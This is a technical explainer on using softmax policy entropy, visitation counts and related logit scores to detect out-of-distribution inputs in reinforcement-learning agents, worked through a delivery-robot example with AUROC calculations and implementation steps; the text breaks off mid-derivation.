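# Softmax Entropy and State-Visitation Counts as Signals of Out-of-Distribution Inputs in AI Agents

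## What entropy and visitation counts can tell an agent about an unfamiliar situation

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a numerical reward makes the choices that led to good results more likely next time. No training run covers everything the agent will meet afterwards. In a situation unlike its training, the agent still produces an action, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) points out that learned policies tend to do so without signalling any uncertainty. Researchers call the task of noticing such situations out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Two signals that take little compute are the entropy of the agent's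 output distribution, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its possible actions, and visitation counts, which record how often training reached the same or a similar state.

For example, a delivery robot might learn its job in the dry corridors of one building. At each moment it acts on a state, a description of the current situation that includes the camera image, the robot's position and whether its tray is loaded. Its policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in a state, and this robot has four actions: forward, left, right and stop. One morning a pipe bursts and several centimetres of water cover a corridor. On camera, the water looks smooth and shiny and reflects the ceiling lights, much like a freshly waxed floor. The robot's neural network turns that image into four raw scores, called logits, such as 5 for forward, 1 each for left and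 right, and 0 for stop. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, which gives forward a probability of 96%.

The policy entropy is the Shannon entropy of those four probabilities. It is zero when one action has all the probability, and it peaks at about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) when all four actions are equally likely. In the flooded corridor it is about 0.22 nats, so one action has nearly all the probability. The visitation count is the number of times a state, or a state-action pair, occurred in training, and it is zero for the flooded corridor.

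Floods have caused trouble for deployed robots and driverless cars. The Los Angeles Times' *A delivery robot battles the elements in West Hollywood* (2026) describes a sidewalk robot that drove into a flooded street and struggled to climb the kerb before backing up and finding a way out. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the driverless taxi company suspended service in those cities in May 2026 after its cars drove on flooded roads. These cases illustrate the situation but are not evidence about either signal, because footage of a car standing in water does not show whether its software was uncertain when it drove in.

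### When an input counts as out-of-distribution

An input is OOD if it is unlike the inputs the training process produced, under a stated choice of what counts as alike. Much depends on that choice, but *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field has no generally agreed definition of OOD and often leaves the choice implicit. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with small labelled photographs brightened in steps. The classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness rose. These figures don't show at which step the photographs became OOD.

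For the robot, the choice decides what the count is. If two states are alike whenever the robot stands in the same place, the flooded corridor has a count in the thousands, because the robot drove through it every day. If two states are alike only when the camera images match pixel for pixel, the count is zero, but so is the count of nearly every dry corridor. (Pseudo-counts, which estimate a count from similar states, exist to escape this.)

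*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works; the paper's example is a smudge on a robot's camera lens. A semantic anomaly changes how the environment works, so that the same action in the same state leads somewhere else, as when wheels slip on a wet floor. The paper includes both in generalised OOD detection, whereas Haider and colleagues would reserve the OOD label for semantic anomalies because sensor noise doesn't affect the environment's dynamics. The flooded corridor counts as OOD under both definitions, since its wet floor changes how the robot moves.

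A situation can be unfamiliar to an agent only because the goal has moved. In CoinRun, a jump-and-run video game used as a test environment, an agent can train on levels where the coin is always at the far right. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, recounts that such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training, but runs past it to the right-hand wall when the coin is placed at random. The physics, the walls and the coin are all familiar to the agent, but their arrangement is new.

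Familiar states can also occur in an unfamiliar order. Suppose the robot arrives at the parcel depot after its delivery instead of before. Training reached each of these states often, so counts of single states stay high, and only counts of transitions or longer histories would be low. Nasvytis and colleagues tested detectors on a related change, in which noise that had been independent across time steps began to depend on its own earlier values. The leading detectors, which applied their alarm rules to one time step at a time, did not detect this change.

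This last problem arises because a robot's action affects what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's answer on one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next. If the robot drives forward into the water, the next image shows more water, the wheels start to slip, and each further step may take it further from anything in training. Sinha and colleagues stress that this feedback loop is why the usual assumption of independently drawn inputs fails in robotics.

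An agent's behaviour also shapes its training record. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a small grid world from left to right through a door. Their detector used a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and flagged observations that differed too much from the prediction. When they started the agent on the right-hand side, the detector flagged the back of the door. The agent could have turned round to look at it at any time in training, but doing so earned no reward, and the agent soon stopped doing it. After the agent trained from both sides, the detector's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 in one test with the goal disabled. The researchers leave open whether the back of the door should count as novel. Visitation counts are ambiguous in the same way, because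 a low count may mean that the building has changed or only that the robot never had a reason to go there.

### Undecided or inexperienced

More training removes only some kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The robot has never driven through water, for example, but it would learn what happens from a few hundred supervised trips through puddles. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity, and more data would not reduce it. Plaut's example is a coin flip. A robot at a junction with two equally short routes to the same office is in a similar position. If its policy splits probability evenly between the routes, its entropy is 0.69 nats after a thousand visits and may well be the same after a million, even though nothing is wrong.

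The entropy of a single network's predictions cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard decomposition, which uses a collection of networks that fit the training data about equally well. The entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual networks, which is the aleatoric part, plus a term for how much the prediction depends on the choice of network, which is the epistemic part. With only one network, the epistemic term is zero by construction, so all of the entropy counts as aleatoric, even if the real cause is that training did not cover similar situations.

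Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that policy entropy should be higher in unfamiliar states. Acting well usually means acting non-randomly, so successful training should lower entropy in the states the agent visits and leave it higher in states it never visited. In their CoinRun experiments, entropy did fall over the course of training. The claim about unvisited states is weaker, because nothing in training keeps entropy high there. A network's output in an unvisited state depends on which learned features respond to it. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks, which may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to fit the dog.

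Softmax entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the available actions, while a visitation count measures how often the agent visited a state during training. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | High visitation count | Low visitation count |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | A dry, straight corridor the robot has driven thousands of times; it goes forward. | The flooded corridor, which resembles a waxed floor; it goes forward at 96%. |
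| **High entropy** | A familiar junction with two equally short routes; probability splits between left and right. | A heap of chairs across the corridor, unlike anything in training; probability spreads over left, right and stop. |

Entropy cannot single out the situation in the top right cell, where entropy and the visitation count are both low and the agent is confident without experience. The agent's entropy is 0.22 nats in the flood and 0.69 nats at the familiar junction, so any threshold low enough to flag the flood also flags the junction. A visitation count singles out the flood easily, provided that the chosen definition of similarity treats wet and dry floors as different.

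The CoinRun agent may not belong in this cell. It runs competently to the wrong place, but that does not establish that its entropy is low. In the experiments Plaut reports, one of the two best help triggers was based on the agent's maximum softmax probability (the probability of its most likely action), which suggests that the output distribution carried some trace of the change.

### Scoring a detector

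With a threshold, either signal becomes a detector that flags a state when its entropy is too high or its visitation count is too low. Two figures describe how well the detector works, and a small invented example shows both.

Suppose the robot's engineers measure its entropy in four familiar states and three unfamiliar ones. The familiar values are 0.05 nats in the dry corridor, 0.10 in the lift lobby, 0.30 at a narrow doorway and 0.69 at the junction. The unfamiliar values are 0.22 in the flood, 0.50 in a corridor with the lights out and 1.10 at the heap of chairs. With the threshold at 0.40, the detector catches the dark corridor and the chairs but misses the flood. It also flags one of the four familiar states, the junction, so its false-positive rate (the share of familiar inputs it flags) is 25%. To catch the flood as well, the engineers have to lower the threshold to about 0.20, but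 then the detector also flags the doorway and the false-positive rate doubles to 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs detected against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, three unfamiliar states and four familiar ones form twelve pairs. The flood has the higher entropy in two of its four pairs, the dark corridor in three and the chairs in all four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

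Published values for policy entropy are in this range or lower. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents on four CoinRun levels each and counted every state from the unrestricted level generator as OOD. Across the eight policies that learned the game well enough, the median AUROC was 0.63 with the final policy. Oddly, it was higher, at 0.74, with a snapshot from after the first training update, when the network had barely learned to play.

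An AUROC can also hide what happens at a usable false-positive rate. Li and colleagues set thresholds for a range of image classifiers so that 95% of familiar images passed, a false-positive rate of 5%. Entropy and similar scores computed from the logits then missed over 60% of the OOD images on average. (In that paper the name "FPR@95" belongs to the 60%, because the authors treat familiar images as the positive class.)

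### Novelty, error and danger

Under Sedlmeier and colleagues' labels, a state from a new level counts as a miss if it raised no alarm, even if the agent then played it perfectly. Whether that is fair depends on whether the alarm is meant to detect novelty, likely error or danger. An input is novel if it is unlike training, error is likely if the agent will probably choose badly, and a situation is dangerous if a bad choice, or sometimes a good one, could do serious harm. Papers on OOD detection switch between these three goals, and a detector can do well on one and poorly on another.

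Guérin and colleagues distinguish whether an input is novel from whether the model gets it wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argue that a safety monitor ought to reject anything outside that set, using novelty only as a proxy. A classifier may correctly label a brightened photograph even though it never trained on one, and may mislabel an ordinary photograph from its training distribution. Similarly, the robot may cross a new carpet without trouble but misjudge a glass door that it has already misjudged a hundred times.

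Their definition needs a correct answer for every input, which an agent, unlike a classifier, often lacks because many different policies can be equally good, as Haider and colleagues note. They instead want a detector to raise an alarm when a change to the environment is severe enough to hurt the agent's performance, and not when the change is minor. This makes novelty and error coincide by definition. It works for clearly severe and clearly minor changes, but they concede that it may oversimplify the cases in between, where most of the difficulty lies.

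There are also different kinds of novelty. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which covers runway detection for landing aircraft, distinguishes inputs outside the operating conditions that engineers specified, inputs within those conditions but outside the training data, and inputs on which the model fails. If the robot's specification is "dry indoor floors", the flood violates it but the new carpet does not, though neither appeared in training. The paper adds that leaving the specified conditions may lower performance without necessarily making anything unsafe.

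Neither entropy nor a visitation count measures how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on what happens after the choice. The robot's entropy would be 0.22 nats over either two centimetres of clean water or a live cable. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the wall instead of the coin makes a plain error in a novel situation, but Plaut notes that it does no harm. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian could cause a disaster with that one mistake.

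Stopping is not always harmless either. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo later had to pause service in San Francisco because cars that would not drive through water were blocking intersections.

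## Computing an entropy score from an agent's outputs

The figure of 0.22 nats for the flooded corridor comes from two short formulas. If the network outputs logits z₁ to zₙ for n actions, softmax gives action i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

and the Shannon entropy of those probabilities is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where an action with zero probability contributes zero. Sedlmeier and colleagues use this H directly as the score of their detector, PEOC, so it needs no training beyond that of the policy. Three cases with four actions show the range:

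| Action probabilities | Entropy in nats | Entropy divided by ln 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the three unlikely actions together have only 3% of the probability but account for about four fifths of the entropy. Small changes in the probabilities of actions the agent almost never takes can therefore change the score noticeably.

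The last column divides the entropy by its largest possible value, ln n, which puts agents with different numbers of actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This normalization works less well when the number of legal actions changes from state to state. Suppose the robot can only go forward or stop while it is in the lift, and it splits its probability evenly, giving an entropy of 0.69 nats. The same probabilities then score 1, the maximum, if the entropy is divided by ln 2 for the two legal actions, but 0.5 if it is divided by ln 4 for all four. If only one action is legal, dividing by the log of the number of legal actions means dividing zero by zero. It is safer to keep the raw entropy, record the number of legal actions next to it, and compare states that have the same number.

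Software often uses a mask to remove illegal actions before the agent chooses. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the *MaskedCategorical* class sets the probabilities of masked actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, according to its documentation. Masking can change the entropy a great deal even though the network's output stays the same. In the flooded corridor, a rule against going forward would remove the logit of 5 and leave 1, 1 and 0, raising the entropy from 0.22 to 1.02 nats. At the junction with two equally good routes, masking the left turn would lower the entropy from 0.69 nats to almost zero.

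Entropy before masking is therefore the better measure of the network's own uncertainty about which action to take, but its weakness is that it also depends on the logits of masked actions. These logits have no effect on the policy's training loss in that state, so their values there depend on what the network learned elsewhere. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that agents trained with masks still behaved usefully when run without them, which suggests that the logits of masked actions are not arbitrary, at least in the environment the paper used.

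### History: the 2016 baseline for classifiers

Researchers first used softmax outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs with classifiers, which label inputs and take no actions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, scored each input to ordinary trained classifiers by its maximum softmax probability. They measured how well this score separated a classifier's normal test data from data of another kind and, separately, right answers from wrong ones, using images, text and speech.

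A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. A classifier of handwritten digits reached 0.85 against letters in printed typefaces. Text was sometimes harder. A system trained on newspaper articles to label parts of speech reached only 0.61 when the unfamiliar text came from weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel point out are unusually close to newspaper style.

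They mainly warn against reading the maximum probability as confidence. When they fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average maximum probability was 91%. The AUROC for the same noise was still 0.90, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank, and the classifier usually gave real digits an even higher maximum probability. A maximum probability of 91% may be low for one network and high for another, and it doesn't mean that the answer has a 91% chance of being right. The same caution applies to the robot's 96% for driving forward.

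*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its score, by then five years old, as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

### Other scores from the same logits

Entropy and maximum softmax probability are two of several scores that need only a single run of the network. duo-ai's *Logit Algorithms*, the documentation of software for agents that ask for help, lists these two and three others. The margin is the difference between the two largest probabilities, the maximum logit is the largest raw score before softmax, and the energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits, ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)). A low value of any of these three, or of the maximum softmax probability, counts as uncertainty. duo-ai negates the entropy so that the same rule applies to all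 five.

The maximum logit and the energy score retain the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. With three actions, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and an entropy of 0.67 nats. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential and their total by e¹⁰, so the probabilities stay the same. The log-sum-exp, which the energy score uses, rises from 2.24 to 12.24.

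For the delivery robot, the scores might look like this. The logits are in the order forward, left, right, stop.

| State | Logits | Max. probability | Margin | Entropy | Max. logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | 9, 5, 5, 4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 9 | 9.04 |
| Flooded corridor | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 5 | 5.04 |
| Familiar junction | 0, 9, 9, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 9 | 9.69 |
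| Heap of chairs | −6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.10 |

In this example, the energy score separates the flood and the chairs from the two familiar places, which none of the three probability-based scores can do. But the logits here are made up, and a real network might not produce larger logits in the dry corridor than in the flood.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) argues that image classifiers usually produce larger logits for familiar inputs. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the difference that a detector needs. In one pair of images from the paper's experiments, the maximum softmax probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one,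 while the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 51% of the unfamiliar images across six sets, and the energy score missed 33%. The energy score's gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919, and its AUROC was lower than that of the maximum softmax probability on two of the six sets (textures and house numbers).

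They attribute the larger logits to training, which pushes up the logit of the correct class, and this logit dominates the log-sum-exp. However, the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, in training or on new inputs, and neither do policy losses that depend only on action probabilities. An agent's logits may or may not be larger in familiar states, so this needs to be measured for each agent.

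For agents with few actions, the maximum logit and the energy score are nearly the same. The log-sum-exp of n logits lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus ln n, so the two differ by at most 1.39 with four actions but by as much as 6.91 with a thousand classes.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) explains that maximum softmax probability also has a problem when there are many similar classes. A classifier may divide its probability among several classes that look alike, so a familiar image gets a low maximum. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are quite distinct, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.902, barely above the 0.901 for maximum softmax probability. On Places365, which has hundreds of kinds of scene, using the maximum logit instead raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came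 from artificial images of blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On real photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

Later comparisons don't agree on a best score. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that a softmax score with an adjusted temperature generally separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum logit, because it uses all the logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) tested three image networks and found that maximum softmax probability worked best for ResNet-50d, energy for MobileNetV3 and maximum logit for Swin Transformer. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested all five scores on agents in 19 environments, along with other ways of deciding when to ask for help. No method performed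 best in more than three environments.

Even scores based on probabilities, such as maximum probability, margin and entropy, can rank two states differently. Suppose the action probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in one state and (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) in another. The first state is more uncertain by maximum probability and margin, since both are lower there. The second is more uncertain by entropy, which is 1.09 nats against 0.69 for the first. Entropy is therefore better for detecting probability spread over many actions, and margin is better for detecting ties between two. With only two actions, all three scores rank states in the same order. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score equivalent to entropy on their classifiers and found that its results correlated highly with those of maximum probability, so the choice may matter little in practice.

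### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before softmax. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. For the logits in the flooded corridor, the entropy is 0.22 nats at T = 1, 0.85 at T = 2 and about 0.01 at T = 0.5. An entropy value therefore means little without the temperature.

Changing the temperature can also change which of two states has the higher entropy. At T = 1, the familiar junction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a state with logits (3, 0, 0, 0) has 0.53. At T = 5, the junction has 1.10 and the other state has 1.35. As T grows, entropy differences depend increasingly on how widely the logits vary, and the junction's logits vary widely even though two of them tie. A high temperature would therefore make this detector less likely to flag the junction.

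*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used this effect in a detector called ODIN. ODIN keeps T at 1 during training, then tunes it to separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The tuning uses a set of unfamiliar images, which an agent's engineers may not have. Without such a set, T = 1 is the natural default, and the score should use it even if the agent samples its actions at a different temperature.

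### Agents whose outputs are not action probabilities

Some agents have no policy entropy to compute. A value-based agent estimates the total future reward it expects after each action, called the action's Q-value, and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Softmax can turn the Q-values into probabilities, but Q-values are in units of reward, so the result depends on an arbitrary temperature T. With Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and 8 and T = 1, the entropy is 1.16 nats. If the designers multiply all rewards by ten, the Q-values become 100, 90, 90 and 80, and the entropy falls to about 0.001, although the task and the best action are the same.

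A second problem with Q-values is that they can be close together because the choice of action hardly matters. In an empty corridor, a robot that turns slightly left can correct itself a moment later, so all four Q-values may be nearly equal even in a familiar state.

Agents with continuous actions, such as a wheel speed, usually have a Gaussian policy. The network outputs a mean for each action dimension, and the agent samples around it with a standard deviation σ. The corresponding quantity is differential entropy, which for one dimension is

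h = ½ ln(2πeσ²) ≈ 1.42 + ln σ

and which adds up over independent dimensions. It can be negative, and it depends on the units. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second gives −0.88 nats, while the same spread expressed as 10 centimetres per second gives 3.72.

The formula does not include the mean, so the entropy can vary between states only if σ does. In much common code, σ is the same for every state. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes a standard implementation of PPO, the algorithm that Sedlmeier and colleagues also used. In its continuous version, the logarithm of σ is a learned parameter that starts at 0 and does not depend on the state. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.distributions* shows the same approach in its default Gaussian policy, and DI-engine, another library, has "independent"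 as its default setting for σ.

Such a policy has the same entropy in the dry corridor, in the flood and in front of the chairs. Every comparison between a familiar and an unfamiliar state is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and any threshold flags either every state or none. The fault is easy to overlook because the code still returns a plausible number at each step.

Other designs let σ depend on the state. Stable-Baselines3 has an option, `use_sde`, that ties σ to the network's hidden features. In the RLlib library, σ depends on the state unless users turn on the constant version, according to *PPO nan in actor logits*, a thread on the library's forum. The ICLR Blog Track post cites a 2021 comparison in which constant and state-dependent σ performed almost equally well. A detector can measure changes in a state-dependent σ, but training does not ensure that σ grows in unfamiliar states.

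Some policies also pass the sampled action through the tanh function to keep it within limits. Stable-Baselines3 returns no entropy for these policies because no exact formula is available, and its code comments suggest averaging the negative log-probability of sampled actions instead. That estimate does depend on the mean, since tanh squeezes together actions near the limits. A robot driving close to full speed would therefore get a lower entropy score than one at half speed with the same σ, even if both situations were equally familiar.

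### Procedure

1. Find out what the network outputs. If it outputs logits for a fixed list of actions, continue. If it outputs Q-values, choose and record a temperature, and treat the result as a rough score. If it has a Gaussian policy, print σ in several different states; if σ never changes, use a different signal.
2. Freeze the policy and its preprocessing. The PPO code that the ICLR Blog Track post describes rescales observations by a running average and often clips them to between −10 and 10. If the average keeps updating after training, it can gradually absorb the change that the detector is meant to notice.
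3. At every step, save the raw logits before the code applies a mask and before it samples an action. The sampled action alone shows nothing about how close the alternatives were. Save the mask too, with the number of legal actions.
4. Take the logits from the network's last layer and not from the probability object built on top of it. Debian's *categorical.py*, a copy of PyTorch's source file, shows that this object subtracts the log-sum-exp from the logits it stores. Entropy is unaffected, but an energy score computed from the stored values is zero in every state.
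5. Subtract the largest logit from all of them, which prevents numerical overflow without changing the probabilities, and apply softmax at T = 1. Compute H, counting zero probabilities as zero. If the agent uses masks, compute a second entropy over the legal actions only.
6. Compute the maximum softmax probability, margin, maximum logit and energy score from the same saved logits. Add the largest logit back when computing the energy score. Check the signs: Liu and colleagues define energy as minus the log-sum-exp, so high energy means unfamiliar, whereas duo-ai uses the name for the log-sum-exp itself, so a low value means unfamiliar.
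7. Test the code on known inputs. Four equal logits should give 1.39 nats, and (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) should give equal entropies but energy scores that differ by 10.
8. Run the agent through familiar episodes and store every score with its state, the policy version and the temperature.

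## Why entropy misses some novel inputs and flags familiar ones

Even correct code gives the flooded corridor an entropy of 0.22 nats and the familiar junction 0.69, although a novelty detector should score the corridor higher. Errors like these have four main causes. First, a network can become more confident as its input moves away from the training data. Second, a familiar state can offer several good actions. Third, the training method can raise or lower entropy everywhere. Fourth, a network can discard the features that make an input new.

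### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks contain ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a classifier with these units gives one class a probability close to 1 if its input grows large enough in nearly any direction.

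A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

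where the vector vₖ and the constant aₖ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, while the constants stay the same. So for almost every x and any ε > 0, there is a scale α at which one class has a softmax probability of at least 1 − ε.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling. It also requires that no two classes have the same vₖ in any region, since the logits of two such classes would never separate. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it.

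Suppose a simpler robot chooses only between forward and stop, and the logit for forward exceeds the logit for stop by a gap equal to half the reading of a single sensor. The probability of going forward is then 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| Sensor reading | Logit gap | Probability of forward | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

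If readings never went above 2 in training, a reading of 20 probably means the sensor is broken, yet it produces the lowest entropy in the table. A higher temperature doesn't solve this, because it divides every gap by the same T, and a reading T times as large restores the original confidence.

The theorem applies directly only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values can't. A robot's other inputs, such as wheel speed or motor current, may have no limit unless the software clips them, as the PPO code in the previous section does at −10 and 10.

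Hein and colleagues also tried to fix this problem by changing the training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images, made from scrambled photographs or random pixels, and added a penalty for high confidence on them. A stronger version, ACET, searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalises that instead. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, both versions lowered the average maximum probability on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. When an optimiser altered the noise to raise confidence, the average was 1.000 with ordinary training, 0.985 with the simple penalty and 0.112 with ACET. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

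The benefit carried over to some real images but not others. ACET raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC against photographs of house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852. A flood that looks like a waxed floor is probably more like the CIFAR-100 case.

The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they still consist of ReLU units. The researchers multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. ACET raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They conclude that only a different architecture would solve the problem. They prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the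 training data.

### Why softmax scores still work on many images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, cite AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for detecting unfamiliar images with softmax scores on standard tests. The scores would be useless for this if the theorem described what usually happens on such images. They argue that the usual two-dimensional illustrations are misleading. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point, but an unfamiliar photograph is not a magnified version of a familiar one.

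Their explanation is that the later layers of a deep network respond to patterns that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those patterns at full strength or in the usual combinations, so the last layer's values tend to be smaller. Smaller values bring the logits closer together, which raises entropy. To test this, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and gave it about 100 million random inputs. The inputs it classified most confidently all had features resembling the training digits.

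*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a related pattern in image and text models across eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a constant close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that constant is the frequency of each class in the training data, which usually has high entropy. The paper also reports exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

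An agent's constant output may well have low entropy. Suppose the delivery robot went forward on 85% of training steps and chose each of the other three actions on 5%. If its policy fell back on these frequencies in an unfamiliar place, the entropy would be 0.59 nats, lower than the 0.69 nats at the familiar junction. In CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, an agent that ignored its input would do best by mostly moving right. Kang and colleagues trained their networks on fixed datasets, so it is unclear how closely agents trained by trial and error follow the same pattern.

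### Familiar states with several good actions

At the familiar junction, high entropy describes the policy correctly but does not show that the input is novel. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) studied this confusion between ambiguity and novelty by adding ambiguous digits, which had more than one plausible label, to a training set of handwritten digits and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing could be low, high or anything in between. Training on more digits left the entropy roughly unchanged.

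This confusion matters when a system uses entropy to decide what to learn next. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and compared methods for choosing more from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy peaked at 50% when they chose images by softmax entropy. It reached 70% with 240 labelled images when they chose by how unusual an image's internal features were. An agent that requested help whenever its entropy was high might similarly waste requests at junctions.

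Entropy is a better sign of novelty when familiar inputs have little ambiguity. This is largely true of the image tests in Pearce and colleagues' paper, and they limit their claims accordingly. Agents often have several equally good actions, so their inputs are probably more like Mukhoti and colleagues' ambiguous digits.

Some of an agent's entropy may come from choosing between actions that do the same thing. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels that includes CoinRun. The agent has 15 actions in every game, but only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects, depending on the game. Between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from actions with identical effects. For example, if two of a robot's commands both mean stop, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them has an entropy of 0.69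 nats, but the robot always stops.

Adding up the probabilities of identical actions before computing the entropy easily fixes that problem, but it doesn't help at the junction, where left and right lead to different corridors. Engineers could instead compare each entropy with the usual value for that place, so that 0.69 nats would count as normal at the junction. This would remove the false alarm, but the flood would still go unnoticed if the flooded corridor's entropy were the same as the dry corridor's. An ensemble can separate ambiguity from lack of data, but it requires training and running several networks.

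### How training sets the level of entropy

Suppose an agent has two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, and d is the logit of action 1 minus the logit of action 2. If p is the probability of action 1, the expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. Its slope with respect to d is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

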